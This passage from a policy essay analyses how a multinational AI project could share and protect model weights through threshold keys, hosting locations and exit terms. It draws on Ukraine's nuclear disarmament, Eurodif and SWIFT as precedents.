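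Estimates of how long Ukraine needed to gain full control range from six months to a year and a half. Time magazine reported that Russian officers expected Ukraine to break the codes in six months to a year. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate*, citing unnamed Western analysts, gives 12 to 18 months. Neither figure is strong evidence, since the Russian officers had an interest in raising the alarm and historians disagree about whether Ukraine ever tried to gain control. Russia also made the job harder. According to the National Security Archive's *Ukraine Chronology*, a Russian official told the American embassy in May 1993 that Russia had removed the flight codes from all the cruise missiles at Ukrainian bases.

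Working codes would not have given Ukraine a lasting arsenal. Budjeryn notes in her doctoral dissertation that the country had no plants to make warheads, enrich uranium or extract plutonium, and nowhere to test a weapon. It depended on Russia to service the warheads. Budjeryn and Sinovets (2018), in *Denuclearization Again?*, cite a 1993 Ukrainian study that put uranium enrichment five to seven years away. They also quote the analyst Bruce Blair, who thought in 1995 that Ukraine could assemble a first deterrent from what it had inherited at little direct cost.

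Ukraine used the warheads to bargain instead. In February 1992 Kravchuk stopped sending short-range weapons to Russia, and transfers resumed in April after Yeltsin agreed that Ukrainians could help verify their destruction. By the end of that year the foreign ministry was claiming a right to own the weapons. In January 1994 Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed on terms:

- Ukraine would send the strategic warheads to Russia, which would dismantle them.
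- Russia would pay for the uranium in them with fuel for Ukrainian power stations.
- The United States would pay to destroy the missiles, silos and bombers.
- Russia, Britain and the United States would give Ukraine security assurances once it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons.

Ukraine joined the treaty that December, and the last warheads left in June 1996. Ukraine received the fuel and the money, but Russia broke its assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Pifer and colleagues doubt that keeping the weapons would have served Ukraine better, because it would have lost Western aid and partnerships during a severe economic contraction. Still, Ukraine gave up weapons it could not get back in return for a promise that Russia could later break.

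A host that seized encrypted weights would be in a weaker position than Ukraine, because the key is not in the file and no amount of work on the file would decrypt it. A host with chips that hide the weights would be much closer to Ukraine's position, because its engineers could study the device containing the secret for months. If they extracted the weights, the host would be better off than Ukraine, because weights need no servicing and do not wear out.

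The founders would also need to know beforehand which locks work. Historians still don't know whether the weapons in Ukraine had electronic locks. Budjeryn's history of the arsenal assumed that all the short-range weapons did, but the Russian general in charge of nuclear storage later wrote that Russia's forces were not fully equipped with them until 1993.

### One enrichment plant or three

Urenco and Eurodif were both founded in Europe in the early 1970s to enrich uranium for power stations. Urenco, whose designs Khan copied, belongs to Britain, Germany and the Netherlands and has a plant in each country. Eurodif belonged to France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran and had one plant, in France. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, a treaty among the three owners governs Urenco, whereas French law alone governed Eurodif. Eurodif's partners other than France had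 no access to the technology, which made it hard for them to judge decisions about the plant.

In 1974 the Shah of Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant. In return Iran could buy 10% of the output, and it paid another $180 million in 1977 for future deliveries. The plant opened in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. The new government had little interest in nuclear power, so it cancelled the agreement and asked for its money back.

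France argued that Iran owed money for the services it had cancelled. French companies that had lost contracts then asked French courts to freeze the loan repayments due to Iran, according to vLex's law report of *Ministry for Economic and Financial Affairs (Iran) v Société Framatome*. France repaid $330 million in 1986, and the two governments settled the rest at the end of 1991, which brought Iran's total to $1.6 billion. By then Iran wanted uranium again, but France refused to deliver any, saying the contract had expired in 1990.

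Iran remained a shareholder throughout. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif, so its indirect stake was 10%. Iran never received any enriched uranium. Like the foreign shareholders in Bostrom's proposal, it had a claim to money but no means of using the plant.

The case is evidence of how little a partner can do after a quarrel when everything is in one country. Iran got its money back after 12 years, partly because France had borrowed it and could be made to repay. It could not get the product because France controlled the only plant. The case does not show a host cheating a loyal partner, since Iran's own government cancelled the deal.

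Urenco has never had a comparable quarrel, and its owners are military allies, so its stability is weak evidence about its design. But if the British, Dutch or German government left, it would still have an enrichment plant on its own soil, and so would the other two. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 and still hosts its Urenco plant. The drawback of the three-plant design was that it spread sensitive technology to more places.

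If a joint AI project had a single training site in the United States, its other members would be in Iran's position. Their shares might entitle them to compensation, but an American court might decide how much, probably only after the model was out of date.

### SWIFT moves its data

SWIFT, a bank cooperative based in Belgium, carries the messages banks send to order payments. It used to store every message at two centres, one in the Netherlands and one in Virginia, so that either could take over if the other failed. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained records from the Virginia centre by subpoena. Newspapers revealed this in June 2006, and European data-protection authorities found that SWIFT had broken privacy law.

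SWIFT could not ignore a subpoena for data held in Virginia, so in 2007 it decided to build a centre in Switzerland. By the beginning of 2010 it was storing messages between European banks only in Europe, and American officials had to ask the European Union for them. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement on these requests in February 2010 and accepted a revised one in July. Under the revised agreement, the EU's police agency checks each American request.

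After the move, the United States could no longer get those messages by itself with a subpoena to SWIFT's American centre. It still had influence over SWIFT, which suspended several Iranian banks in November 2018 after the United States restored sanctions on Iran, although the EU opposed those sanctions. SWIFT also took about two years to move the data after deciding to do so, and it could not recover the records the Treasury already had.

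A second full copy in another country protects against breakdowns, but it also gives another government a way to take the data. Moving the copy still helped with payment records, because new messages mattered more than old ones. Moving a model's weights after the host has copied them would help much less, since the host could keep using its copy as long as the model was worth running.

### Four ways for nine founders to break up

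Suppose again that the nine founders in MacAskill's plan have 160,000 chips, half in the United States and 10,000 in each of the other countries. They use the six-of-nine lock, and each keeps a copy of the encrypted file. The plan does not specify where the finished model would run, so suppose it runs in the United States and Japan, on chips that do not hide the weights.

| Break | Who can open the stored weights | Who holds a running copy | Where the project's chips are | What new key shares repair |
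|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand leaves | The other eight | The United States and Japan | 10,000 in New Zealand, 150,000 elsewhere | They make New Zealand's share useless |
| The United States leaves | The other eight | The United States and Japan | 80,000 on each side | They shut it out of the stored file, but not its running copy |
| The five English-speaking founders split from the other four | Nobody | The United States for the five, Japan for the four | 120,000 against 40,000 | Nothing |
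| The United States seizes its site during training | The other eight | Both sides have the unfinished model | 80,000 on each side | They protect only files locked later |

If New Zealand leaves, the lock works as the founders intended. New Zealand has one share and an unreadable file, and would need five other members to help open it. The remaining eight can still open the weights, though any three of them could now prevent it, down from four. They would issue themselves new shares, still requiring six to open the weights, and destroy the old ones.

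New Zealand could keep using the 10,000 chips on its soil unless the other members could switch them off. Running at a third of peak speed, the chips could do as much computing in about 230 days as Epoch AI estimates went into training GPT-5. Its returning engineers would know the training method, so New Zealand could build its own model within a year if it had the power supply and the data.

If Japan left instead, the arithmetic of the key would be the same, but Japan would take a working model with it because the founders chose to run the weights there.

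If the United States left, any six of the other eight members could still open the stored file and issue new shares, and the eight could run the model on their own 80,000 chips. The United States would lose access to the file but would no longer need it, because it already has the model running at home. It also has about 1.4 million other chips on which to run more copies. Both sides would have the same model, but the United States would have far more computing power.

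The other eight would be worse off if they had given the United States the veto it would probably ask for. They could not open the stored weights, so Japan's running copy would be the only one they could use.

If the members split five against four, neither side has the six shares needed to use the key. The larger side cannot fix this by issuing new shares of the same key with a lower threshold, because that would also take six of the old shares. If the chips need licences signed by six founders, neither side could renew them, and all 160,000 chips would stop within days. A licence rule that works well against one rogue host could shut down the whole project in an ordinary disagreement.

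If the threshold were five instead of six, one side of a five-to-four split could always open the file. But five founders could then take the model against the wishes of the other four, and 56 of the 126 possible groups of five exclude the United States. The founders have to choose between the risk that nobody can use the stored weights and the risk that a bare majority takes them.

A seizure during training differs from the other breaks because the weights being trained have never been locked. In data-parallel training every site has a full copy, so the seizing host and the rest of the project have the same unfinished model. The important difference between them is how quickly each can finish training it.

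Suppose the run needs 100 days on all 160,000 chips, and the United States seizes its site on day 50. Ignoring losses from distance, the remaining time would be as follows.

| Who finishes the run | Chips | Days still needed |
|---|---|---|
| The other eight founders | 80,000 | 100 |
| The United States, with its project chips | 80,000 | 100 |
| The United States, adding a tenth of its other chips | 220,000 | 36 |
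| Germany, if it seizes its own site instead | 10,000 | 800 |
| The other eight founders after a German seizure | 150,000 | 53 |

Germany would gain almost nothing by seizing its site unless it also took over many private chips. The United States would finish two months ahead of its former partners. New key shares would keep it from opening snapshots that the others locked later, but would not slow it down. Pipeline-parallel training would change the result, because the United States would have about half the layers and neither side could continue without replacing the layers it lacked.

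### Where the model runs matters more than who holds the key

These breaks suggest that where the copies run affects the outcome more than the rules for the key do. One way to test this is to change one condition at a time in a single break, the American departure. The table assumes that a host can read any weights running in its territory.

| Where the finished model runs | Any six founders can open the stored weights | Six can open them, but the United States has a veto |
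|---|---|---|
| Only in the United States | Both sides have the model | Only the United States has it |
| In the United States and Japan | Both sides have the model | Both sides have the model |
| Only in Japan | Only the other eight have it | Only the other eight have it |
| Nowhere | Only the other eight have it | Nobody has it |

Whether the United States leaves with the model depends entirely on whether the model was running there, not on the key rule. The key rule matters to the other eight members when none of them has a running copy, because they can then recover the model only from the stored file. The rule also decides the outcome for everyone while the model remains locked.

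The test supports the claim only if the weights are readable. If the weights on the American chips were unreadable, the United States would leave with machines it might eventually break into, a position close to Ukraine's in 1992.

MacAskill's division of compute makes it hard for the founders to use location as a safeguard. Half of the chips are in the United States, so a model that runs on most of the project's chips has to run there. To keep the weights out of the country, the founders would have to leave the US chips for other work, which would waste much of what they had paid for.

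Running the model in more countries makes a deadlock less harmful because both sides are more likely to have a copy. Nine founders can split five to four in 126 ways. If only one country runs the model, one side always ends up without it. With two host countries, both sides have a copy in 70 of the 126 splits, with three in 105, and with four in 120. Real splits would follow alliances, so these counts are only a rough guide. The founders could improve the odds by choosing hosts that are unlikely to take the same side.

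Every additional host is another member that could leave with the model. A host with few chips of its own poses less danger, but it is also less useful, because 10,000 chips in one country may not be enough to serve nine founders.

### Terms for leaving

The founders could agree on exit terms before they start, while nobody knows who will want to leave. The obvious choices are to let every member leave with a copy of the model, to delete it, or to have a third party keep it.

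If each founder leaves with a copy of the model weights, the copies are easy to verify. The founders would open the file together, and each would check that its copy has the same fingerprint as the others and answers test questions correctly. The United States would gain most because it has the most chips. Members that mainly fear exclusion, such as Germany or the Netherlands, might also accept, since even a copy they can run only slowly is better than none.

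A founder that joined to stop one state from dominating the others would object to a term that gives each member a copy of the weights when they fall out, because it replaces joint control with equal copies when trust is lowest. The term also rewards leaving if any departing member can claim a copy, since a government could join, pay its contribution and leave as soon as the model was finished. The founders could limit this by releasing copies only if the whole project dissolved.

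The lock would also make the exit term fail when the members most needed it, because after a five-to-four split nobody could open the file to make the copies. The founders could avoid this by giving a trusted outsider a way to open the file if the project dissolved, but they would then depend on that outsider.

Once a model has been running, members cannot verify that it has been deleted, because nobody can count the copies of a file, and a copy on a drive in a safe would leave no trace. The other members would therefore have reason to doubt even an honest host. Verification was easier when Ukraine gave up its Soviet warheads in the 1990s, because Ukraine and Russia could count them and Ukrainian officials could watch Russian workers take them apart.

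Deletion is much more credible for a finished model that the members have kept encrypted. If four of the nine founders destroy their key shares, the remaining five cannot decrypt it. A founder that wanted the model deleted would have to trust only three others to destroy their shares, instead of all eight. It would still have to trust that the training sites had erased their unencrypted weights.

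Deleting the shared model would set the weaker members back most. If the departing members kept their chips and knew the training method, each one's compute would determine how long it took to train a replacement. For a run as large as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, the United States would need about 16 days using a tenth of its chips outside the project. The other eight founders would need about four weeks using their 80,000 chips together, and any one of them alone would need about 230 days. The United States could therefore accept deletion with fairly little loss. The members most likely to want deletion are those that consider the model dangerous, and they would also need a promise that nobody would train another.

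A third party could store the encrypted model file, and perhaps a key share, without being able to use the model itself. Or it could run the model for all the former members, as a neutral version of Eurodif. Inspectors could check that the third party's machines were running the agreed software and serving everyone. They could not check that the former hosts had erased their own copies, which is also the problem with an agreement to delete the model.

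Kazakhstan offers a partial precedent. After giving up its Soviet warheads, it worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency to set up a bank of reactor fuel that guarantees supplies to states that follow the agency's rules, according to Budjeryn (2022). But a buyer owns the fuel once it leaves the bank, whereas a model on a keeper's chips would remain under the keeper's control. Its users would have to trust the keeper for as long as they needed the model.

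Some states would not agree to a keeper. Arms Control Today describes a Russian proposal that Iran enrich its uranium in a joint venture on Russian soil, and suggests that Iran was reluctant because of its experience with Eurodif. SWIFT's suspension of Iranian banks in 2018 also shows that a keeper outside the United States can give way to American pressure. Small members with few chips would still gain the most from a keeper, because they could do little with their own copy. The United States would have little reason to agree, since it could run its own copy and would not want other governments to have a permanent source of the same capability.

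A key share held by a third party would help less in a deadlock than it seems to. Suppose the founders had given a tenth share to Switzerland and still required six to open the file. If the founders split five to four, Switzerland could give the five the sixth share they needed, but the four would still be one share short even with its help.

| Exit term | Can the members verify it? | Who would probably prefer it | Who would probably object |
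|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leaves with a copy | Yes | The United States, and members that fear exclusion | Members that fear domination by one state |
| The members delete the model | Only if nobody has ever run it, and then only partly | Members that think the model is dangerous | Small members that could not train another |
| A third party keeps it | They can check the keeper, but not the former hosts | Small members with few chips | The United States |

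Ukraine and Iran both accepted payment as part of their settlements, and the founders could also write payment into the exit terms. Payment is easy to verify, and a member that had contributed money but hosted few chips might prefer it to a model it could barely run. But Iran waited 12 years for the full amount, so the founders would do better to deposit the money at the start with a bank outside every member's territory.

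Carrying out the terms also takes time, and governments change. Belarus was the first of the three smaller states that inherited Soviet nuclear weapons to vote to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in February 1993, and it did not ask for compensation. In July 1995 its new president, Alyaksandr Lukashenka, stopped the removal of the last 18 missiles. They left only in November 1996, after the Russian defence minister visited to settle the matter. A founder that agreed to give up its running copy could change its mind in the same way. Partners could reduce this risk by proceeding in small steps, for example by releasing part of the payment each time a host let inspectors wipe a hall of machines. They would still not know whether the host had copied the model first.
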